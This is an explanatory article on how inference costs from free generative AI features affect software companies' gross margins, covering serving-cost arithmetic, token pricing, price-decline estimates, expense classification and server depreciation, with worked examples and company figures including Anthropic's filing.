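# Do free generative AI features raise software firms' cost of goods? Inference cost and margins

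## Why does an AI feature change the economics of software?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, computer code or speech on request. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, companies began adding generative AI features to existing products such as search engines, office suites, design tools and language-learning apps. Many charge nothing extra for these features, but each answer takes computing power, which the company pays for even if the user pays nothing.

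Software has traditionally been expensive to write and cheap to supply, and software companies have kept a far larger share of their revenue than most businesses do. The worry is that free AI features will raise the cost of supplying software and shrink that share. Checking whether this has happened requires looking at company accounts and knowing a few terms.

### Reading a company's accounts

A listed company publishes an income statement, which starts with revenue, the money from sales, and subtracts one group of costs after another. The *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007), from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, compares the statement to a set of stairs with revenue at the top.

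The first large deduction from revenue is **cost of revenue**, the expense of delivering what the company sells. Older industries call it cost of goods sold. For a carmaker it is mostly steel, parts and factory wages. For the language-learning app Duolingo it is mainly the fees that app stores and other payment channels charge, plus hosting (the servers on which the app runs) and AI costs, with customer support a much smaller item.

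**Gross profit** is revenue minus cost of revenue, and **gross margin** is gross profit as a percentage of revenue. **Operating profit** is gross profit minus operating expenses (research, sales and marketing, and administration), and **operating margin** is operating profit as a percentage of revenue.

A company that buys a server spreads the price over the years it uses the server, and the portion recorded each year is called depreciation. The SEC's staircase puts depreciation below gross profit, but Duolingo and the file-storage company Dropbox both include some of theirs in cost of revenue.

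Dropbox (2026) reported revenue of $2,521 million and cost of revenue of $501 million for 2025. That left gross profit of $2,020 million, a gross margin of 80%. Operating expenses were another $1,331 million, which left operating profit of $689 million, or 27% of revenue.

Dropbox's gross margin was 83% in 2024. In 2025, its cost of revenue rose 12.5%, mostly because of data-centre equipment and facilities, while revenue fell 1.1%. Gross profit fell by $83 million, but operating profit rose by $203 million because the company had cut its workforce and spent far less on research and marketing.

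At Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, by contrast, cost of revenue rose 12% from a year earlier in the quarter that ended on May 29, 2026. Revenue grew 13%, so gross margin stayed at 89% and gross profit rose by $668 million (Adobe, 2026). A rise in cost, a fall in the margin percentage and a fall in profit are different things, and people who say AI "hurts margins" may mean any of them.

### Why software kept so much of its revenue

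In theory, software has high margins because the expense lies in writing the program, and a firm can spread that expense over a thousand customers or a hundred million. Digital goods can be copied at zero cost, as Goldfarb and Tucker wrote in *Digital Economics* (2019), and one person's use of a program leaves no less of it for others.

In practice the cost of one more user was never quite zero. Most business software now runs on the vendor's own or rented servers, and customers subscribe to it, an arrangement known as software as a service. The vendor pays for storage, network traffic, support staff and card fees. But these are small sums per head. Dropbox has more than 700 million registered users, so its entire cost of revenue in 2025 works out at roughly 70 cents per registered user for the year. The average paying user brought in $139. (Many registered accounts are presumably dormant,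 so an active user costs more than 70 cents. The gap is still very wide.)

The usual estimate of a software company's gross margin is 75% to 90%, which is accurate for strong companies and generous for the rest. Dropbox (80%) and Adobe (89%) fall within that range. The investor Tunguz found a median of 76.1% among 69 listed companies that sell software to businesses, with the middle half between 68.7% and 81.2%. NYU Stern's *Margins by Sector (US)* (2026), a data set kept by the finance professor Aswath Damodaran, lists 71.7% for 309 American software firms. The figure for the whole US market is 37.8%, so even this lower software figure is nearly twice as high.

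Software companies with high gross margins can still lose money. In Tunguz's sample, the median net margin, which is what remains after all expenses including interest and tax, was slightly below zero. These companies spend nearly all their gross profit on engineers and salespeople, so a few points of gross margin matter a lot to them. A company that makes 76 cents of gross profit on each dollar of revenue and spends 77 cents on other expenses has nothing left to cover a new cost.

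### What changes when each use costs money

**Inference** is running a trained AI model to answer a request. Training, which builds the model, is a separate, earlier expense. Models read and write in **tokens**, or fragments of words, and the companies that sell access to models charge by the token. *Explaining inference cost* (Rijo, 2026) describes inference as the recurring expense of a model in production, which grows with each added user. The **serving cost** of a feature is what the firm spends on computing to produce one response or complete one task. It depends on the model and the length of the answer, among other things.

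*The Headless Firm*, a 2026 paper on how AI alters the boundaries of companies, treats training as a one-time investment and inference as a running cost that grows in proportion to use. Training resembles the cost of writing a program, which a firm can spread over all its users. Inference is more like the steel a carmaker buys for each car. With traditional software, the cost of serving one more user approaches zero as the firm grows, but with inference it does not. A bigger firm may negotiate a lower price per token or keep its machines busier, but twice as many answers from the same model still require roughly twice as much computing.

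Use also varies between people far more than price does. Nicolo (2026), in *Something Is Changing in the Unit Economics of Software*, compares a casual user who triggers five model calls with a heavy user who triggers a hundred. In older software, both cost the vendor almost nothing. With AI, the heavy user costs many times more, but both pay the same on a flat monthly price. Even a high price does not guarantee a profit. Rijo recounts that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that the company was losing money on its $200-a-month plan because subscribers used it more than expected.

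Nicolo also cites a survey by the investment firm ICONIQ of about 300 executives at software companies that build AI products. The respondents projected an average gross margin of 52% on those products for 2026, up from 41% in 2024 but still well below the software norm. These figures cover only the AI products, so the effect on company-wide margin could be much smaller for an established firm that adds one AI feature to a large existing business.

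The biggest change is in the cost of free users. Duolingo had 133.1 million monthly users at the end of 2025 and 12.2 million paying subscribers, or about ten other users for each subscriber (a few of the ten are relatives on a family plan). At Dropbox the ratio is closer to 38 registered accounts per paying user. When a free user cost almost nothing, these ratios helped the firm, because free users recommended the product to others and some subscribed later. Once free users trigger inference, the cost per subscriber rises with the number of free users. If a firm has 24 free users for each subscriber and each free user costs ten cents, that comes to $2.40 per subscriber, almost a quarter of the price of a $10 plan.

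Some firms have already responded to these costs. Rijo reports that on October 9, 2026, Google limited free accounts for its Gemini chatbot to one model, the inexpensive Flash-Lite, and kept its costlier models for paying customers. The design company Canva slowed the release of new AI features the same year because they cost too much to deliver, according to Osmonbekov's *AI was supposed to power Canva's next act* (2026).

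### Three ways of giving a feature away

People call an AI feature "free" in at least three different situations, and the accounts look different in each.

A **free tier** is the part of a product that people use without paying. Dropbox lets anyone open an account at no charge, and most of Duolingo's courses are open to all. AI companies have widely adopted the practice. *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (Gupta, 2026) examined the public price pages of AI companies and cloud platforms in September 2026 and found a free tier, a trial or starter credits on 25 of the 44 products with a recorded entry price. A task on a free tier adds to the firm's costs but brings in no money at the time. The firm recovers the expense only if some of these users later subscribe or persuade others to.

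**Bundling** means including the feature in an existing paid plan without a separate price. Microsoft builds Copilot, its AI assistant, into some Microsoft 365 office plans, which Gupta found on sale at $18 to $32 per user per month. The people who use the feature are paying customers, so the firm has revenue to set against the cost, but that revenue does not grow with use. A subscriber who asks Copilot for a summary fifty times a day pays the same as one who never opens it. Unless the firm raises the price of the plan or keeps customers it would otherwise have lost, the feature adds cost without adding revenue.

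In the third arrangement, advertisers pay. Duolingo shows advertisements to people who do not subscribe, and its advertising revenue depends mainly on how many free users it has and how many lessons they complete. Of the three arrangements, only advertising lets revenue rise with each use, as inference cost does. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) presents a mathematical model of AI services that can earn money from advertising or subscriptions. In the model, a free query costs the operator the same to serve with or without an advertisement. Profit therefore depends on whether **monetisation**, the revenue the firm earns per query, user or task, exceeds the serving cost. The model also implies that a higher cost per free query gives the operator more reason to steer people towards the paid plan, above all those already close to subscribing.

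Many products mix the three. Duolingo offers free lessons with ads, plus two paid plans, and the more expensive one includes extra exercises. So if an AI feature is described as free, we still know little about who covers its cost.

### An example firm

A hypothetical company has 100 million monthly users, of whom 4% pay $10 a month. Its monthly revenue is $40 million and its cost of revenue is $8 million, which leaves a gross profit of $32 million and a gross margin of 80%, the same as Dropbox's. It has 24 free users for each subscriber, a ratio between Duolingo's and Dropbox's.

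The firm now adds an AI feature, such as a button that drafts or summarises a document, and offers it to everyone at no extra charge. A quarter of free users, or 24 million people, use it for 20 tasks each a month, a total of 480 million tasks. Among subscribers, 60%, or 2.4 million people, use it for 100 tasks each a month, which adds 240 million and brings the monthly total to 720 million.

If a task costs half a cent to serve, the monthly bill is $3.6 million. Cost of revenue rises 45%, from $8 million to $11.6 million, gross profit falls 11%, and gross margin falls nine percentage points to 71%. Free users account for $2.4 million of the $3.6 million. If the firm had limited the feature to subscribers, gross margin would have fallen only to 77%.

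At half a cent a task, the feature adds 50 cents a month to the cost of serving a subscriber who uses it, out of the $10 that subscriber pays. It adds ten cents for a free user. Before the feature, the firm's whole cost of revenue was only eight cents per user, so this free user now costs more than twice as much as the average user used to.

The result depends heavily on the cost of a task. With revenue held at $40 million, each tenth of a cent per task takes 1.8 points off the gross margin:

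| Serving cost per task | AI cost per month | Cost of revenue | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI feature | none | $8.0 million | $32.0 million | 80% |
| A twentieth of a cent | $0.36 million | $8.36 million | $31.64 million | 79.1% |
| Half a cent | $3.6 million | $11.6 million | $28.4 million | 71% |
| Five cents | $36 million | $44.0 million | −$4.0 million | −10% |

At a twentieth of a cent a task, the feature lowers gross margin by 0.9 of a point. An outsider reading the accounts would probably miss this, since it is well within the normal variation of a software margin. Gross profit reaches zero at about 4.4 cents a task. At five cents, the firm spends more on delivering its product than it earns from selling it, before paying its engineers.

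These costs are all plausible. Using price lists from October 2026, Rijo calculates that requests of the same length can cost from just under 0.05 cents to about 11 cents, depending on the model and how much hidden reasoning it does before answering.

The table also deliberately assumes that the new feature neither attracts subscribers nor prevents cancellations, that the plan still costs $10, and that there are no advertisements. In practice, new subscribers, fewer cancellations, a higher price or advertising could bring in money to offset the cost. The firm could also limit free use or switch to a cheaper model. Evidence is needed to determine whether real companies, after making such choices, resemble the row where gross margin barely moves, the one where it drops by nine points, or the one where the product loses money on every sale.

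## What does one AI response cost to serve?

For the example firm, everything turned on the serving cost of a task, and that cost starts with a chip. A data centre pays for a chip by the hour, through purchase or rent, and the chip gets through a certain number of tokens in that hour. The cost of a token is the hourly cost of the chip divided by the tokens it actually produces. The cost of a response follows from there:

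*cost per response = (input tokens × cost per input token) + (output tokens × cost per output token)*

Input is everything sent to the model: the user's question, any attached document, and the standing instructions the firm includes with each request. Output is everything the model generates, including any hidden reasoning before the answer.

### What an hour of chip time costs

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Zhuang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the Chinese medical-software company Winning Health, itemises the hourly cost of one Nvidia A800 chip. It spreads the purchase price of 120,000 yuan over three years, which gives depreciation of $0.64 an hour. Electricity, including cooling, adds $0.08 and maintenance $0.06, for a total of about $0.79 after rounding. This excludes the server around the chip, the network and the staff. Renting a comparable chip from a cloud company cost $2.82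 to $5.64 an hour.

About four fifths of the owner's cost is depreciation, which accrues whether or not the chip is in use, so the cost per useful hour depends heavily on how busy the chip is. At 70% utilisation, it is $1.13. If the chip works only six hours a day, it is $3.16, and renting at the cheapest cloud rate for those six hours would have been cheaper. Consumer apps and office tools have this problem because they need enough machines for their busiest hour but get little use at night.

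A firm that buys tokens from a model company pays only for what it uses. The model company pays for the time its hardware sits idle and presumably includes that cost in the token price.

### How many tokens come out of the hour

*Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025), from the research group Epoch AI, presents a mathematical model of this step. The time a group of chips needs to produce the next token is the time they spend communicating with each other, plus the time they take to read the AI model from memory or to do the arithmetic, whichever is longer. Erdil tries many combinations of the number of chips and the number of simultaneous requests, calculates the cost of each at a rent of $2 per chip-hour, and keeps the setups that no other setup beats on both speed and cost.

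For Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized model that Meta lets anyone download, a good setup uses seven Nvidia H100 chips and handles 136 requests at once, each at 107 tokens per second. The chips cost $14 an hour in total and produce about 52 million tokens an hour, which works out to $0.27 per million tokens. The same calculation gives $1.10 for DeepSeek-V3, a much larger Chinese model, and $4.53 for the original GPT-4, whose design Erdil takes from an outside report. These costs apply under good conditions, when enough requests are waiting to fill every slot.

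The 136 simultaneous requests matter more than anything else in that sum. To write one token, the chips must read the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) from memory, and one reading can serve many users. Engineers call this batching. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through the case of Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model that takes up 500 gigabytes, on a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, reading the parameters takes 868 milliseconds in total however many people are waiting, and each user adds only about half a millisecond. A lone user would therefore get about 1,150 tokens a second out of the whole rack. A hundred users would get 109,000 between them, and 870 users about 670,000. The rack costs the same per hour in all three cases, so a token for the lone user costs nearly 600 times as much as one in a full batch. Past about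 870 users the arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and a bigger batch only makes everyone wait longer. (Real racks do worse. After calibrating its figures against 111 test runs, Epoch puts the peak nearer 400,000 tokens a second.)

The Winning Health team saw the effect on a much smaller scale when it ran 2,993 medical requests through one of its models on two chips. Running 48 requests at a time instead of eight shortened the run from 2,034 seconds to 774 and cut its cost from $0.89 to $0.34, or about a hundredth of a cent per request.

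Batching has a price in speed. When the same team raised an older model from eight simultaneous requests to 128, the cost of the run fell from $0.61 to $0.17, but each user now received 7 tokens a second instead of 31. That is uncomfortably slow for anyone watching the text appear. At the other extreme, the fastest setup that Erdil finds for Llama 3 70B reaches 189 tokens a second by putting 24 chips to work on a single request. At $2 per chip-hour this comes to roughly $70 per million tokens, or 260 times the cost of the efficient setup for less than twice the speed. (A slightly larger batch would probably be almost as fast and far cheaper, but the curve is steep at that end.)

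Sellers charge more for faster processing. Google Cloud charges 1.8 times its standard rate for priority processing and half the standard rate for batch jobs, which can wait. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also halves its price for batch work. A free feature that summarises documents overnight can use the batch rate, but a chat assistant can't because it has to reply promptly.

All of this favours large providers. A company that runs its own model for a few thousand users will rarely have hundreds of requests to process at once, so it pays for mostly empty batches.

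### Why output costs more than input

A model can read a whole prompt at once, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. It writes one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it, and the arithmetic units are mostly idle while the chip reads from memory again for each one. Erdil estimates that a chip serving Llama 3 70B uses about 17% of its arithmetic capacity when writing and probably 50% or more when reading. Input should therefore cost about a third as much as output, and the gap can reach a factor of five. Anthropic and Google currently charge five times as much for output as for input on the two models priced below, which is at the upper end of this range.

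Long prompts make each output token more expensive. The model stores data on everything it has read, and the chip must fetch that data again for each new token. For Mistral Large 2, a prompt of 100,000 tokens (a longish novel) requires fetching 36 gigabytes per output token. At $2 an hour for the chip, fetching alone costs at least $6.06 per million output tokens, compared with a total of $0.27 per million for Llama 3 70B with short prompts. Some models store less, and DeepSeek-V3 stores about a sixth as much. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips could write 20 billion tokens a second if every prompt were 8,000 tokens long, but only 500 million, a fortieth as many, if every prompt were 128,000 tokens long.

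The seller can also save money by keeping the stored notes when many requests begin with the same text, such as a firm's standing instructions or a manual that every customer asks about. This practice, called caching, avoids reading the text again in full. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* lists the terms for its earlier small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Storing a text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and each later reading costs a tenth of the normal price. Caching therefore saves money from the second use, because 1.25 plus 0.1 is less than 2. Storage for an hour costs twice the input price and saves money from the third use. Google charges 5% of the input price for cached text on its Gemini 4 models, though its August 2026 price list for developers also includes an hourly storage fee for several older models.

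### One request at list prices

A request with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens is a normal size for a "summarise this" button. The input is about three pages of text and the output is most of a page. Rijo's range for requests of one length, from under 0.05 cents to about 11 cents, is consistent with the sellers' own pages.

At the low end, Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* page lists a price of 10 cents for a million tokens of input and 50 cents for a million tokens of output, as long as the prompt is no longer than 100,000 tokens. A request with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens therefore costs $0.0002 for input and $0.00025 for output, a total of $0.00045, or less than a twentieth of a cent. At the high end, Gemini 4 Argon, one of the two most expensive models on Google's Gemini 4 list, cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens in October 2026, or $0.009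 for the same request.

Argon's October price was a promotion that ended on November 30. Since December 1 the price has been $4 and $20, and the same request costs $0.018.

| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | 2,000 tokens in, 500 out | With 10,000 reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.00045 | $0.0055 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | $2 / $10 | $0.009 | $0.109 |
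| Gemini 4 Argon, since December 1 | $4 / $20 | $0.018 | $0.218 |

The last column adds 10,000 tokens of hidden reasoning, which Google Cloud bills as output (the same billing is assumed for Haiku). The user still sees 500 tokens, but the bill is twelve times higher.

If the example firm used the plain Haiku request for its 720 million tasks a month, its gross margin would fall from 80% to 79%. Argon at the December price would lower the margin to about 48%. Argon with reasoning on every task would cost $157 million a month, nearly four times the firm's revenue.

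Caching lowers these figures a little. If 1,500 of the 2,000 input tokens are standing instructions already in Haiku's cache, the request costs about $0.0003 instead of $0.00045. Web search raises them. Beyond a free monthly allowance, Google charges $14 per 1,000 searches by a Gemini model, or $0.014 each. That is about 30 times the price of the uncached Haiku request, so when a cheap model searches the web, the searches may cost more than the tokens.

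### Price and cost are different things

A list price may be well above or below what the seller spends. Argon's price doubled overnight on December 1, but it's very unlikely that Google's cost of running it did. Google also lets developers use several models free within limits, and in exchange uses their content to improve its products.

Evidence on how far prices exceed costs is patchy. Erdil found that companies selling access to two Llama models charged less than twice what it cost to rent the chips. Competition holds those prices down because anyone can run an open model, so the makers of closed models may be able to charge much higher markups. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, argues that they do. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, an early reasoning model, while the Chinese company DeepSeek charged $0.55 for its rival R1, which Du takes as proof of OpenAI's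 market power. The gap is weaker evidence than that, because DeepSeek's model may have been cheaper to run, or DeepSeek may have sold it at a loss. The gap does show that list prices are a poor guide to cost.

The same response from the same model could cost two firms very different amounts, depending on whether they rent the model or run it on their own chips. An app that rents a model pays the list price or a negotiated lower one, including any profit the seller makes. For a firm that owns its chips, the costs are depreciation and power.

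Google is one of the owners, and it has published unusually detailed figures, though for energy rather than money. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, measured electricity at the power supplies of the machines that serve the Gemini app. The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours. Active AI chips used 0.14, ordinary processors and memory 0.06, idle machines kept ready for surges and breakdowns 0.02, and cooling and other building overhead 0.02. A narrower method, which counts only the active AI chips as many earlier studies did, gives 0.10 watt-hours, so the choice of boundary changes the result by a factor of 2.4.

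At 14 US cents per kilowatt-hour, the rate in the Winning Health calculation, the median prompt's 0.24 watt-hours cost about 0.003 cents. Electricity was roughly a tenth of the hourly cost of the A800. If that share were the same at Google, the prompt's full hardware cost would be about 0.03 cents, close to the price of the Haiku request. This is a rough guess, since Google designs many of its own chips and doesn't pay Nvidia's prices for those.

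The 0.24 watt-hour figure is a median, but a firm's bill depends on the average, which a small share of very long requests can pull far above the median. The figure also leaves out training, images and video. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy for the median prompt fell 33-fold in a year, and Google has reported a large fall in the cost of AI answers in Search.

### How fast prices are falling

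Researchers agree that a given quality of answer gets cheaper every year, but their estimates of the decline range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year, mostly because they measure different things.

The highest estimates of price decline come from Epoch AI. On each of six benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), it tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match a well-known model's score. Depending on the test and the score, the price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold per year. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold per year. In March 2023, reaching that score took GPT-4 itself, at $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, Microsoft's small Phi 4 model did better for $0.12. Epoch AI noted in a later review that the trends cover April 2023 to March 2025, and the steepest falls came in the last year of that period.

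In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI concedes that its earlier study ignored reasoning models, which may cost little per token but write many more tokens, and that companies can train small models to do well on particular tests. Its new rough estimate is a 5-fold to 10-fold fall per year, below the top of its earlier range. For example, in April 2025 a model needed 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December 2025 a newer model needed 5 million, but its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months.

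Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, find the same 5-fold to 10-fold range with a better method. They price a full benchmark run, counting every token the model used, and estimate how that price changes over time at a constant score. The data run from April 2024 to late 2025. On the science questions, the price fell 31-fold a year for the best-scoring models but only 1.7-fold for the weakest. The software engineering estimate is based on 19 models, too few to rule out that the price did not fall at all.

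Du finds much slower price declines. Du compiled 62 launch and price-change records from 2020 to 2026, sorted the models into three price tiers, and fitted a curve to each tier. Prices halve every 1.10 years in the cheapest tier, a fall of about 47% a year, and every 1.55 years in the middle tier, a fall of about 36% a year. Du finds no clear decline for flagship models. The fits are weak, with time explaining 19% of the variation in the cheapest tier, 31% in the middle tier and 3% in the top tier. The method also misses some of the decline, because a model that becomes cheap enough drops out of its tier.

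Both kinds of number can be right, and which one applies to a firm depends on its product. A firm with a fixed task, such as summarising emails, can move to a cheaper model each time one becomes good enough, so its price falls at something like the rate Epoch measured. For example, Anthropic launched Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 at $1 and $5 per million tokens, ten times the price of the better Haiku 5.5. A firm that promises its users the newest and best model buys from Du's top tier, where prices have hardly moved. New models can also cost more than the ones before them. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite costs about 50% more than Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for the example request.

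### Why the bill can still grow

The monthly bill is the number of tasks times the tokens per task times the price per token. Of these, only the price is falling. A chat answer used to need a short prompt and a few hundred words of output. Firms now attach whole documents, switch on reasoning, and build agents that call the model at each of a task's many steps.

Agents are the extreme case because the model rereads the whole history at every step. Suppose an agent starts from the same 2,000-token prompt and takes 20 steps, each time writing 500 tokens and getting 1,000 back from a tool, such as a web page or a spreadsheet. In total it writes 10,000 tokens and reads 325,000. On Haiku 5.5 that costs 3.75 cents, about 83 times the single answer. With caching, on the terms Anthropic set for Haiku 4.5, it costs about 1.2 cents, or 26 times the single answer. Even if token prices fell to a fifth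 of today's level, the cached agent would cost about five times what the single answer costs today. If the example firm turned its button into such an agent at today's prices, its gross margin would drop from 79% to about 59%. On Argon the same agent costs about 38 cents with caching and $1.50 without.

Reasoning has a similar effect. Among the models in *Beyond Benchmarks*, one that wrote out long chains of thought produced four times as many output tokens as the team's next version and cost ten times as much to run ($3.47 against $0.34). It also scored lower on the medical test.

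The price of reaching any given benchmark score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the benchmarks on the models of the day stayed flat or rose. Newer models were larger and reasoned for longer, which offset the fall in price. Some runs of the software-engineering test cost thousands of dollars.

Total use is growing faster still. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world's token use was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce tokens was growing 3.4-fold. Meta's 85,000 employees reportedly used 60 trillion tokens in one month, about 700 million each. Part of the growth comes from new users and from uses that only became worthwhile once tokens were cheap, so total growth overstates the rise in tokens per task. Epoch's ranges for current demand and capacity also overlap, and it can't tell how many of the tokens come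 from small, cheap models. But if demand outgrows supply, Epoch expects the best models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones.

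## Does the cost of free use show up in cost of goods?

The cost of free use shows up in cost of goods only if the company records it there. A finance department can record the computing behind a free AI answer under cost of revenue, research and development, or sales and marketing. Gross margin falls only if the department chooses cost of revenue. Operating profit falls by the same amount in every case, because companies subtract all three expenses to calculate it.

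Companies that own their servers also choose how many years to depreciate them over, which changes how much of the purchase price they record as an expense in a given year.

### Where the bill can go

Some costs are easy to classify. The computing that answers a paying customer belongs in cost of revenue, since the customer bought the answers. Training a model is a research expense, and so is an AI coding assistant used by the company's own engineers.

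The cost of serving free users is hard to classify. A Hacker News user called bfirsh, who runs a company that sells inference, wrote that it usually goes under sales and marketing, as a cost of acquiring customers. Another user replied that practice varies, and that a firm that learns from free users' data might charge some of the cost to research. These forum comments show how people in the trade reason, but not how many firms account for the cost in these ways.

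The free-sample argument is strongest for a two-week trial and weaker for someone who has used a product for six years without paying. It fails where free users see advertisements, because the firm is selling their attention, so the cost of serving them is part of the cost of delivering what the advertiser bought.

Established software firms differ in how they account for the ordinary hosting costs of free users. Dropbox counts storage for both free and paying users in cost of revenue. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites and has a large free tier, puts the network costs of its free customers in sales and marketing. Dropbox's 80% gross margin therefore reflects a cost that Cloudflare's leaves out.

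### What the rules require

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes American accounting standards, and the SEC adds requirements for listed companies. SEC rules list the lines that an income statement should contain, including the costs of products and services and of selling and administration. Management judges which line a free user's computing belongs in, subject to the auditor's agreement. The firm should make the same choice each year. If it moves a cost from one line to another, it has to disclose the change, and it normally restates earlier years to match.

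The SEC's staff are stricter about depreciation. A company may leave depreciation out of cost of revenue, but it must say so in the label, and the staff object if it then shows a gross profit, which would not account for the cost of the servers.

SEC staff raise points like this in comment letters, which are written questions about a company's filings. The SEC publishes the letters and the company's replies no sooner than 20 business days after the review ends or, for a company selling shares to the public, after its registration takes effect. Anthropic filed for its share sale on October 26, 2026, and Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, expected trading to begin in mid-November at the earliest, so any letters about its accounts could not appear before about mid-December. PitchBook (2026), writing before the filing was public, thought such letters could add 60 to 90 days to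 the review, though it was concerned with who would control the company rather than how it classifies computing costs.

A FASB standard issued in 2024 requires listed companies to break down each main expense line into items such as pay and depreciation, starting with financial years that begin after December 15, 2026. Investors will then see how much depreciation is in cost of revenue and how much is in research. Rented computing isn't one of the required items, so a firm that buys tokens from a model company can still include that cost in a remainder that it describes only in words.

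### The example firm's accounts

The example firm earns $40 million a month and spends $3.6 million on its AI feature, of which free users account for $2.4 million. Suppose that it also spends $20 million a month on research, marketing and administration. Its accounts could take any of these forms:

| Where the AI bill goes | Cost of revenue | Gross margin | Other expenses | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
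| No AI feature | $8.0 million | 80% | $20.0 million | $12.0 million |
| All in cost of revenue | $11.6 million | 71% | $20.0 million | $8.4 million |
| Free users' share in marketing | $9.2 million | 77% | $22.4 million | $8.4 million |
| All in research | $8.0 million | 80% | $23.6 million | $8.4 million |

The feature lowers operating margin from 30% to 21% whichever expense line the firm records its cost under. The classification in the last row might be defensible during a small test, but it would be hard to defend once millions of people use the feature every day.

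If the firm had kept the feature for subscribers only, it would also report a 77% gross margin, but its operating profit would be $10.8 million instead of $8.4 million. An investor who looked only at gross margin could not tell a firm that gives the feature away from one that doesn't.

The gap in gross margin widens as free use grows. If free users doubled their use, a firm that records everything in cost of revenue would see its gross margin drop from 71% to 65%. A firm that charges free use to marketing would still report 77%, though both firms would earn $6 million.

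A firm that books free use as a marketing expense still has to work out the free users' share of the bill. The $2.4 million figure divides the bill by tasks, and free users account for two thirds of those. But they are 91% of the people using the feature, so a firm that divided the bill by head would book $3.3 million as marketing and report a gross margin of 79%. Dividing by tasks is fairer, since a subscriber here uses five times as much computing as a free user.

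### Buying servers delays the cost

So far the example firm has rented its computing and recorded the rent as an expense in the month of use. Suppose it instead buys servers for $120 million to run the feature. It pays the full price at once, but if it expects the servers to last six years and spreads the price evenly over that time, it records only $20 million of depreciation a year.

With annual revenue of $480 million and other costs of revenue of $96 million, gross margin is then about 76%, leaving aside electricity and upkeep. With the same servers and users, depreciation would be $24 million and gross margin 75% if the firm assumed a five-year life for the servers, or $40 million and 72% if it assumed three years.

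Cutting the assumed life of a new server from six years to five raises its yearly cost by 20%, and cutting it from four to three raises it by a third. The effect is bigger for servers a firm already has, because it must spread their remaining value over the years left. After two years on the six-year plan, the example firm has $80 million of its servers' cost still to record. Moving to a five-year life leaves three years instead of four, so the yearly charge rises from $20 million to $26.7 million.

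The delay matters most for a firm that keeps buying servers. If the example firm spends $120 million on servers every year, depreciation is $20 million in the first year, $40 million in the second and $120 million in the sixth. With flat revenue, gross margin falls from 76% in the first year to 55% in the sixth, although the firm spends the same cash each year. A healthy gross margin in the first year or two of a building programme is therefore weak evidence that AI is cheap to run.

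The largest owners of servers have mostly lengthened the period over which they depreciate them. Microsoft went from four years to six in July 2022, and Alphabet, Google's parent, did the same in January 2023. Alphabet said the change cut its 2023 depreciation by $3.9 billion. Meta moved to five and a half years in January 2025 and expected to cut that year's depreciation by about $2.9 billion. Each $100 billion of servers now adds $16.7 billion a year to depreciation at Microsoft or Alphabet and $18.2 billion at Meta, compared with $20 billion if the period were five years.

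At the start of 2025, as Meta was lengthening its estimate of server life, Amazon cut its own estimate for some servers from six years to five because technology was moving faster, particularly in AI.

Who is right depends on how long an old chip stays worth running. The Winning Health figures suggest that it could be a long time. Electricity and maintenance for the A800 chip come to only about 14 cents an hour, so once the firm has bought the chip, it is worth running as long as its output is worth more than that. Using it for six years instead of three would cut its total hourly cost from $0.79 to $0.47. Old chips can summarise documents overnight, and there will be work for them as long as computing is scarce. But a data centre with a limited power supply may do better to replace working chips with new ones that produce more tokens from the same electricity.

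A company that trains and serves models on the same hardware must also use judgement to divide the hardware's depreciation between research and cost of revenue.

### What Anthropic reports

Anthropic's main expense figures do not show how much of its computing goes to free users. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing an American company makes before first selling shares to the public, lists it under the industry code for packaged software. Adobe and Dropbox report a cost of revenue, but Anthropic reports a single expense called "compute and infrastructure". This expense was $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

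Anthropic divides its revenue by its computing expense and calls the result compute efficiency. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, inverted the ratio and found that the company spent about $2.51 on computing for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. The figure rose to 58 cents in the third quarter, based on the numbers in Sacra's *Anthropic*.

Sacra warns against subtracting the 48 cents from a dollar to get a 52% gross margin, because the expense includes more than serving customers. If all of it were cost of revenue, the gross margin for the second quarter could be no higher than 52%. If 40% of it went on inference, the share Epoch AI assumed in a separate estimate for OpenAI, the margin after inference computing would be about 81%. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* gives a higher figure. On second-quarter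 revenue, an 85% margin would count only 15 of the 48 cents, so it must exclude more than two thirds of the computing expense.

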